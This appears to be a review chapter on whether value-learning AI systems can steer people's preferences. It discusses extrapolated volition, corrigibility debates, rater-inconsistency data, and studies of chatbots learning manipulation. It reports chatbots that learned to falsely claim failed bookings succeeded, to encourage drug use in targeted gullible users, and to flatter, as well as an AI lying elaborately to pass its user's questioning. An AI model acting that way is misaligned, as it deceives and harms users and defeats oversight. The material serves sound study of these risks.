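People can also try to influence the system that is learning about them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies what a user must do to achieve this when her behaviour misrepresents what she wants. In the model, a deliberate part of her mind decides whether to start on a recommended item, and an impulsive part decides how long she continues. The system's objective is to maximise the time she spends.

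One of the paper's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If she accepts everything, the system will keep playing the singer. She can refuse, which earns her nothing at that step but distinguishes her from listeners who really do want the singer, and the system then switches to calm music. With $\gamma$ for her discount factor, refusing is worthwhile when

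$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{8}{1-\gamma}$$

which means that $\gamma$ has to be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In general, with $r_b$ for the value of the item she prefers and $r_a$ for the value of the tempting one, her horizon must exceed

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

Here the threshold is 5 steps. If she plans less far ahead, she accepts the singer every time, and her total loss keeps growing. If she plans further ahead, she takes a fixed loss at the start. The closer the two items are in value, the longer the horizon she needs. If the singer's songs were worth 9.9, the threshold would be 100 steps, though she would lose only 0.1 on each song. The threshold applies when listeners like her are too few to affect what the system plays by default. If there are enough of them, the system can play calm music from the start.

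Now suppose the system adds a button that she can press to show disinterest, at a cost of 1 point in effort. The button identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. She only has to accept him slightly less than half the time, enough to make him less profitable for the system than calm music. Her first step is then worth about $8/2-1=3$ instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. With $\ell$ for the time she spends on the item she prefers, as a fraction of the time she spends on the tempting one, and $c$ for the cost of the signal, the new threshold is

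$$\frac{r_b-(\ell\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}$$

as long as $c$ is less than $\ell\,r_a$. The formula implies that the button helps least where temptation is strongest. If the singer kept her listening ten times as long as calm music, even a button that cost almost nothing would reduce the horizon only from 5 steps to 4.6.

Shirali does not test any of this on people, and the model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system has correct information about how each type of user behaves. The button also works only because the system has an incentive to respond to it. Even so, the model includes a burden on users that other approaches to value learning tend to overlook. When someone's behaviour is a poor guide to what she wants, she may have to do extra work to make the system learn it, and an impatient person may never find that work worthwhile.

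### Inconsistent people and changeable people

Shirali's result depends on the person being inconsistent. If the woman spent time on music in proportion to its value to her, a system that maximised her listening time would serve her without any effort on her part. The result does not depend on her values changing, since they are fixed in the model. She is like the smoker whose evening and morning preferences conflict, with a system that learns mostly from the evening ones.

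Carroll and colleagues' results hold for anyone whose values can change. Both versions of Bob have complete and transitive preferences, and each would give the same answer however he was asked. Removing preference reversals and framing effects from his answers would therefore not protect him from being influenced. Inconsistency could make his values easier to change, since someone with a weak or unsettled preference probably takes less persuading, but the learner would have a reason to influence him even if his preferences were consistent.

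Riggability depends on whether the learner's actions affect the reward function it expects to end up with, so it requires neither condition. The forum bot can affect that reward function by giving away a password. When the learner relies on people's answers, an optimizer has two main ways to influence the result. It can choose the question, which works only if the answers vary with the method, or it can change the person so that every method gives the new answer.

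These models show that an optimizer rewarded according to the values it learns has an incentive to influence those values. It will favour whichever reachable values yield the most reward, even if nobody instructed it to steer anyone. The models do not show that such a system can instil any values at all. The child has only two careers to choose from, and Carroll and colleagues assume from the start that the system can bring about every cognitive state they consider.

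## Arguments about extrapolated values and reflective endorsement

Bob's usual self and Bob the believer want opposite things from their recommender system, and Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't determine which of them the system should obey. An extrapolation procedure would instead act on what Bob would want if he were better informed and more thoughtful. This helps against steering only if extrapolation can lead to just one version of Bob, or if nobody with a stake in the result can choose which version the system uses.

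### What the procedure extrapolates

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions, such as what a superintelligent AI should do. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky intends the result only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

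Yudkowsky argues that a person's wish to be better can overrule one of his present desires. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but the AI can examine his mind and see that his motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. He would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

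Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will want a banana if he doesn't get one and won't want it if he does. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a more serious case with the same structure, where someone will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he could not understand the result.

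Preference reversals would count as muddle on these definitions. If Fred's final view depended on the order in which he heard some arguments, and both orders were likely, that would count as spread. Yudkowsky therefore anticipated the weakness, and his main protection against it is to have the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent, so this agreement is not a majority vote. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but shouldn't fill their lives with them. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave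 the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

The same essay partly withdraws this protection. Yudkowsky worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first rules with better ones. He decided that the rules about agreement belonged to a possible later society and the starting procedure should include them only if they didn't get in the way. Arbital's later description keeps the basic idea. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with pizza toppings.

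### Choices that give someone a handle

Yudkowsky's description leaves open several choices that designers would have to make before an AI could extrapolate anyone's values. Suppose the AI had to extrapolate the views of Nora, who grew up on a sheep farm, on whether people should eat meat.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Starting self | Nora at a family barbecue | Nora on the day a lorry took away her favourite ewe |
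| Order of learning | Research on animal pain, then the finances of hill farms | The finances of hill farms, then research on animal pain |
| Arguments heard | The hundred that persuade the most people | The hundred that philosophers rate most highly |
| Stopping point | After a year of thought | After a thousand years of thought |

The order could matter even if Nora eventually learned everything, because what she learns early could change how she judges what she learns later. Her brain also can't hold every fact about the world, so the AI would have to select facts for her and put them in some order, as a reader of Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) pointed out. A hundred heartwarming stories might make her care more about other people, and a hundred stories of people mistreating each other might make her care less, even if all two hundred were true.

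People could also choose how far to extrapolate based on the conclusion they hope to reach. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists from al-Qaeda who want to build an AI responsibly, and asks what rules they and he could both accept. He thinks they would ask for a medium-distance extrapolation, which they expect would be far enough for everyone to be persuaded of Islam.

Yudkowsky accepts that the choice of starting rules may matter a great deal. Different reasonable definitions of volition might settle into different stable results, each the best by its own standard, and he does not mind which one people get as long as it is a good place to live. He adds that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could also change the future. The song makes the result underdetermined, but nobody can use it to steer the outcome because nobody can predict its effects. Programmers could steer the outcome if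 they were able to run the procedure, look at the result and try again.

Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The figure comes from information theory, where choosing one of $n$ results takes $\log_2 n$ bits. He calls it gerrymandering to look through the acceptable results for the one that suits the programmer best, and warns against going through as many as sixteen. Suppose that a programmer secretly favours a result that comes up in one run out of ten, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once is

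$$1-0.9^{3}\approx 27\%\ \text{in three tries},\qquad 1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%\ \text{in sixteen.}$$

If the favoured result came up only once in a million runs, sixteen tries would have less than a 0.002 percent chance of producing it. Retrying therefore helps much only if the procedure often produces the favoured result. Honest programmers face a related problem. Arbital warns that if a project tried a dozen definitions before accepting one, it would probably accept the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

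The rule for combining people's wishes can matter even more than any one person's extrapolation. In a version of an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, representatives of different views negotiate, and if the negotiation fails, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in this. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the outcome the other 99 percent want is good. If the negotiation fails, those 99 percent can expect

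$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 100=-0.01$$

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over all the resources in exchange for a promise of no hell. Under this rule, an optimizer would need to change the values of only one person in a hundred, as long as it could make them vicious enough. Arbital concludes that nobody should use random choice as the fallback.

### Philosophers on the fully informed self

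Philosophers had already worked on theories of this kind for decades. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. Michael Smith gave a comparable account of a person's reasons for acting. These theories explain how someone can be wrong about her own good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to try it even though she would love it.

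David Enoch asks why philosophers who think desires make things good appeal to improved desires rather than actual ones. People put fresh batteries in a watch so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If desires make things good, improved desires have no independent fact to match, so it's unclear what the improvement is for. Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares this to an ice cream tasting where the organisers have people clean their palates between flavours and vary the order, which they can do without knowing which flavour is best.

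Someone tasting flavours can correct for order effects by trying them again in a different order, because the first round leaves little trace. Learning about possible lives may change a person permanently. If she has vividly imagined losing a child, she can't clear her mind before imagining a carefree life, and she might have seen the loss differently had she imagined the carefree life first. An AI could start again with a fresh copy of her, but if the copies disagreed, it would still need a way to choose between them.

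The same philosopher had argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), that measuring well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. Connie Rosati attacked such theories a year later. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that these theories replace a person's question "What is good for me?" with the question of what a fully informed "Ideal Advisor" would want her to pursue. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's objection that the adviser's judgements have no authority over the actual person. The theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that those ideals can count among her motives. If so, the AI has to decide how much weight to give an ideal when it conflicts with her other desires. This was easy for Fred and Steve,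 but it often won't be.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that one person can have many ideal selves. His example, Greenie, wants health, friendship, intellectual stimulation and, above all, a protected environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or a violent eco-terrorist. The biologist and the terrorist would be appalled by each other. One could follow the ideal self most like her present self, but several might be equally close, and idealizing was meant to correct her present self's ignorance. Horne also considers a vote among the ideal selves. He suspects that some voting method could always produce an answer, but it would be so complicated that the real Greenie could seldom work out the answer or be moved by it. He prefers to let her choose which ideal self to trust. That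 respects her, but her choice may depend on how the ideal selves are presented.

Nora can't solve this problem by asking her ideal self which method of idealizing to use, because she would need a method to find that self. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can use "what I would mean by wisdom if I were wiser" as a definition of wisdom. But someone can ask what they would mean by it if they knew more, use that answer to ask again, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity but doesn't guarantee a single result. A process that turned Nora into a fanatical stamp collector might also convince her that it was an excellent process because it had taught her the value of stamps. Approval by the final self is therefore a weak test, because many incompatible processes could pass it.

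Another objection is that some of a person's values don't exist until she chooses them. If Nora has never decided what she owes to animals, there may be nothing yet for an AI to discover. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam for the point that people may also value making such choices freely themselves. Similarly, Yudkowsky doesn't want people to consult their extrapolated volitions for moral guidance, because if asking became their only way of reaching an answer, extrapolating their volition would show only that they would ask. In such cases, predicting what Nora would choose can't replace her choosing, and an AI that acts on its prediction first may settle the matter for her.

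If these objections are right, they show that extrapolated values are underdetermined. To gain leverage over the result, someone would also have to control the order, the arguments or one of the other open choices, and be able to foresee its effect.

### Seven approved steps

Armstrong's essay describes a person who deliberately changes his own values in steps. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic, so he becomes Armstrong 2, who is perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favour humans and cares equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define, so he includes all living things. Armstrong 5 finds life hard to define too, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 sees beauty in everything and values it all. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other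 and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a motionless world.

Each version willingly becomes the next, but the real Armstrong rejects the last one. He claims only that his values might develop like this, and he wants his initial values to prevail if the conflict is large. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes an intuition that supports him, that the standards for judging a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own ends.

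A small model shows how stepwise approval can come apart from approval of the result. Let a number measure how widely a person's concern extends, and suppose that each version of him wants it to extend one unit further than it does. The version at $x$ then gives position $y$ a rating of

$$u_x(y)=-\,|\,y-(x+1)\,|$$

The starting self, at position 0, rates that position at −1, position 1 at 0, position 2 at −1 and position 3 at −2. He wants to take the first step, but he would rather stay where he is than end up three steps away. The version at 1 wants to move to 2, the version at 2 wants to move to 3, and so on. The starting self rates the position six steps away, as far as Armstrong 7 is from Armstrong 1, at −5. As with the two Bobs, every version would pass a test for inconsistency. The agenda theorems produce a similar chain from one fixed set of preferences, whereas here the preferences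 change at every step.

The chain in Armstrong's story has no forks, so an optimizer could speed it up or stop it but couldn't redirect it. Redirecting it would require a choice of next steps. If each version would accept either of two next steps, such as caring more about animals or caring more about future generations, six steps allow up to 64 routes, though some may end in the same place. Whoever decides which step to offer can choose among these routes.

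Several readers objected that the steps are badly reasoned. They argued that "more altruistic" is too vague to preserve what Armstrong 1 cares about, and that valuing everything worthwhile is circular. Armstrong replied to one critic that anyone who disliked the example could substitute their own. Yudkowsky commented that he would show the sequence to the AI as an example of what not to do, then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another reader's continuation of the dialogue, the human isn't clever enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him smarter, and the AI asks for the general rule about which upgrades are safe.

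Lukas Gloor defended the procedure by imagining an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man correctly sees where the argument leads, but he is wrong to reject it for that reason. Gloor concluded that the starting self should have no say in the result until he has gone through all the arguments. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004, writing that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. The starting self's horror is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation went wrong. But the final self's satisfaction is no better evidence that it went right, since each self judges by his own values. Going through all the arguments also changes the man, so he is no longer the starting self by the time he gets a say.

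One compromise readers suggested was to have the first and last selves argue with each other, and to count the last self's values only if the first was persuaded. Someone asked how the AI would distinguish persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation. Another suggestion was to allow only two or three steps between a person and his extrapolated self, and let him change the limit later if the extrapolated self approved. In the small model, a limit of two steps would leave the starting self no worse off by his own standards. Raising the limit later would restart the chain, this time with the approval of someone whose values had already changed. The reader who proposed the limit also saw a drawback to caution, since a deeply racist person who could veto every unwelcome change would stay racist.

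### Convergence, small steps and doing nothing

Ideally, none of these choices would affect the result of an extrapolation procedure. If Nora reached the same view of meat whatever her starting mood and reading order, an optimizer would gain nothing by choosing between them. Convergence might also mean that there is a right answer for people to find. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. On that view, a well-informed person who desires something worthless has made a mistake, even if her desires are consistent.

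Armstrong found convergence less encouraging. He argued that if many different people all arrive at a few final positions, the procedure may influence the result more than their values do. He imagined ten trillion moral starting points and only a thousand endpoints. One reader saw nothing wrong with this, since searches for a best solution often have far more starting points than solutions. In Armstrong's example, an average of ten billion starting points would lead to each endpoint, so trying to steer the outcome by slightly changing someone's starting values would usually make no difference. It could change the outcome for people near a boundary between two endpoints, and an optimizer would look for them. Nobody knows how many endpoints human values have or how many people are near a boundary, because nobody has run an extrapolation.

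A more modest defence relies on small steps. An exhausted, frightened person can trust a rested, safer version of herself to think better, and that version may be a good judge of what to do next. She doesn't need a theory of the ideal self to see that sleep would help. This trust is reasonable as long as each step removes an obvious problem, but it weakens once the remaining steps involve competing ideas of what a better person is. Even early steps can favour one side of a conflict, as when a calm week strengthens Nora's patience and weakens her anger about something that deserves it. Each small step then looks safe to the person taking it, as in the line model.

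Yudkowsky's rule of doing nothing where the extrapolations disagree is more robust, because it doesn't depend on knowing which of them is right. If reversing the order of the arguments changed Nora's answer, the AI would do nothing about meat. An optimizer aiming for a ban on meat would have to get the same answer from every order the AI tried, and from many people besides Nora. But the AI would have to run the extrapolation in enough different ways to find the disagreement, because a single run in one order would produce one confident answer and no sign that other runs might differ.

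Abstaining also favours anyone who benefits from inaction. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it. A tobacco company that feared an agreed rule against cigarettes would only have to keep enough people strongly opposed to the rule, without persuading them that smoking is good. The optimizer could then only block things, but that may be enough for its purposes.

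### The valet and the billionaire

An AI could help living people think and then rely on their approval, without having to simulate their future selves. Armstrong examines this possibility in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), where corrigibility means roughly that an AI is helpful to its user and keeps the user in control. He imagines an ageing billionaire who is about to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look at all of them, so the valet could influence the will just by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A good valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose relevant pictures.

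Armstrong then complicates the story. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or should include evidence of flattery if the coaxing fails. Or perhaps the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers it. The valet could then serve the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, or as he thinks he used to be. Each version might leave the money to a different nephew, so the instruction to keep the billionaire in control doesn't settle what the valet should do.

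The valet has even more power if the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity and asks for help working out what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, animals, the billionaire's own community or the number of lives saved per dollar. All of these fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and whichever the valet emphasises may become what the billionaire values. The valet has this leverage over the billionaire's values because the billionaire's preferences have gaps and he has asked the valet to fill them.

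Armstrong argues that a designer could not prevent manipulation by listing forbidden methods if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid lies, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, but one this persuasive could reach the same result by methods nobody had thought to forbid. The designer would have to compare where the person ended up with where they ought to have ended up, which requires knowing the person's true values or at least an acceptable range. An AI that knew those could simply act on them, so Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility is part of the problem of learning human values and cannot replace it.

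The reasoning is sound, but Armstrong assumes unlimited influence for the sake of argument. Existing chatbots are far from that. Even the AI that out-argued champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had a limited effect, which mostly faded within months. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong is also fairly sure that torture could make him accept any system of values. Even if he is right, a rule against torture would prevent this.

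A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the premise that the valet can convince anyone of anything, because the billionaire already finds several charities acceptable. If polite and truthful conversations could lead him to any of five charities, the valet could still choose among those five with lies and threats forbidden. The list of forbidden methods would still protect the billionaire from a charity that only a lie could make him accept. How much such a list achieves therefore depends on how many results honest persuasion can reach, which probably differs between a vague wish to do good and a firm commitment.

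### An honest adviser with a bias

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that a designer can look at what the AI is trying to do instead of at its methods or results. If someone asked Christiano whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted to change his beliefs, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would obey. If it lied, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency, unless the AI lied elaborately. Christiano thinks the difference between an AI that behaves well and one that lies this elaborately is sharp enough to serve as a definition.

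His test addresses the optimizers people usually worry about. For example, a chatbot with secret instructions to sell certain books would have to admit them or lie. The test also takes advantage of the user's ability to correct mistakes. Christiano describes corrigibility as a basin of attraction, meaning that a nearly corrigible AI will accept corrections and so become more corrigible.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described an adviser that would pass the test and still do harm. It openly tells the user that he probably ought to value something he doesn't value now, and offers to explain the most important arguments for and against. It believes what it says, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. It also tries to make its explanations easy to follow, which happens to make them very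 convincing. The user asks many questions and gets honest answers, but still ends up with the wrong value.

Dai then asked whether the AI should obey the user as he was at the start or as he is now. If it obeys the original user, his later corrections don't count, and nothing pulls the AI back towards his original beliefs after a mistake. If it obeys the current user, the basin exists but moves as he changes, and the AI can move it by influencing him. Christiano chose the current user and accepted that the AI could influence the user's values. He said the aim is for the AI to do so in the way the user wants, so that people are no worse off than if they had reflected without it.

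Dai pointed out that the user may not know how he wants his values to change. The AI's habits will then largely determine how they change, and small errors could accumulate into a large change. Another participant suggested that the AI should list every way it could persuade the billionaire and ask which he would approve. This is better than choosing for him in secret, but the AI would still have to order and describe the list, and people's approval of methods may depend on presentation as much as their approval of charities does. The choice-blindness experiments give reason for caution, because people sincerely defended answers that somebody else had given for them.

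Armstrong answered Christiano later in the same discussion. He thought the test improved on earlier versions of corrigibility but wouldn't help much when the user asks to be taught what to value. He also thought that truthful answers can easily mislead. For example, if asked about its purpose, the valet could truthfully say that it wants to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its instructions require, and this would tell the billionaire nothing about the photographs.

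Dai's adviser is not aiming for a particular result, so its influence is closer to drift than to steering. If a person's values move one unit in the same direction in each of a hundred conversations, they end up 100 units away. If each move is in a random direction along a line, the typical distance is only about $\sqrt{100}=10$. Armstrong hopes that partial safeguards can turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk of this kind. But a bias that stays the same across conversations is more like the first case, even if nobody intended it. A company that could influence which arguments the adviser learned to give weight to would also have leverage over every user, and the adviser could truthfully deny having any hidden purpose.

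By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Dai disagreed mainly about priorities. Christiano agreed that corrigibility leaves these problems unsolved but considered them less urgent. He suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion may have changed people's values, in ways they never endorsed, more than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a larger effect and wanted it to be at least as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion. AI might fall short of this because, as Christiano said, it may improve faster at tasks with quick feedback. A developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but has no comparable way to measure whether that person was right to change it.

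## Evidence from preference data and AI systems in use

Developers get much of their quick feedback from ratings, clicks and thumbs-up buttons. If people use these inconsistently but in a predictable direction, a system trained to win approval could benefit from the inconsistency. But it could also win approval by flattering people or hiding its mistakes, which would work even on someone with consistent preferences. Evidence from real data and products therefore has to show both that a system gained approval and how it did so.

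### Two scores from one rater

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Most datasets can't be used to find contradictions because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice.

The researchers used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They paired requests from the same rater whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms (the maximum is 1). They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of such differences.

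| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar items are not identical. The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven asked for the same thing in different words and that the other four differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of those four, both requests asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one wanted much more graphic cruelty. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases a person gave a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful.

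The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies, and scoring a good answer above a bad answer to the same question is not inconsistent. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but reports 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with 54.9 percent of them inconsistent. The paper does not reconcile the two results. The higher rate hardly changes when the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1, so it probably comes more from differences between the replies than between the prompts.

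### Repeats, wording and order

In 44 of the 65 cases with identical replies, the same chatbot wrote both. These exact repeats are the paper's best evidence that people contradict themselves. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. On different occasions, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

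Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to misreading or confusion, and the last to a real but unsettled opinion.

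The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people give an exact repeat the same score. The classification also depended heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. Careless rating could produce similar scores, although they report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Whatever the cause, random scores for greetings would give an optimizer little to exploit.

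Differences due to wording could be more useful to an optimizer. For the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 percent of people's scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
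|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Many people changed their scores a lot for both the app and the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the choice of wording would barely affect the average. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and anyone who knew this could use it to make such requests look less harmful. However, the paired requests were not perfectly equivalent. One Goldman Sachs request asked about senior executives in general and the other about the chief executive. In a separate survey of 15 people on two pairs of requests, the average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

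Ghafouri and colleagues also define a test for order effects, in which a rater compares the same two replies twice with their positions swapped. They report no results from it, so these datasets don't show whether order affects chatbot ratings the way it affected the philosophers' moral judgements.

### Deciding which raters to trust

Inconsistent raters matter more if removing them changes what a system learns. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

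$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores}}$$

Raters with above-median ratios counted as highly inconsistent. Their harm scores were on average 13 points lower than those of the other raters. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, where a request counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6 percent of requests. The appendix reports that 17 requests changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

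The ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe cases of self-harm will have a high variance within that theme, while one who scores every case at 90 will have none. Excluding people with high ratios may therefore remove some of the raters who draw the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model. But the result shows that whoever decides which raters are reliable can change what a system learns, even if the raters' views stay the same.

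Random disagreement seems to do less damage. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three people independently judged which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair agreed with the unanimous judgements 71.0 percent of the time. A model trained only on unanimous judgements did no better, at 70.9 percent. The experiment tested disagreement between people, not contradictions by one person, but it supports the view that random errors largely average out.

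### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people from their approval alone. The researchers started with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave it positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tested.

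| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Why simulated users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Encourage impulses such as drug use or violence | They wanted support for the impulse |
| Booking travel | Say that a failed booking had succeeded | They could not see the failure |
| Advising on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | They enjoyed the step at first and gave better feedback afterwards |
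| Discussing politics | Agree with extreme opinions | They liked agreement |

Only some of these cases resemble exploiting an inconsistency. The travellers wanted a ticket throughout and approved because the chatbot deceived them. In the political conversations, the chatbot used ordinary flattery. The users considering a risky step come closest, because they were undecided and the chatbot's advice affected both what they did and how they later judged the conversation. This is the kind of influence the dynamic-reward models describe. Someone who asks for support in taking drugs may also have a conflicting wish to stop, but the feedback the chatbot received reflected only the wish to take them.

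The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. In one version of the first setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found little or no change in the trained chatbots. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data in the travel setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

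Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so their experiments cannot show how common such weaknesses are. The experiments show that a system can learn during training to find a weakness and target the few people who have it, without being instructed to manipulate. Williams and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead chatbots to mislead real raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This result also involves deception about facts rather than the exploitation of inconsistent preferences.

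### Flattery in released products

The best-known case in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

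This account is the company's early diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, and several changes happened at once. It supports the idea that optimizing for quick approval can make a chatbot more flattering, but it does not show that anyone's preferences were inconsistent. A user who enjoys praise and gives it a thumbs-up, both now and next month, has consistent preferences. To show that the update exploited an inconsistency, OpenAI would have needed to find users who rewarded the flattery at the time but rejected it when they looked back on the same conversation.

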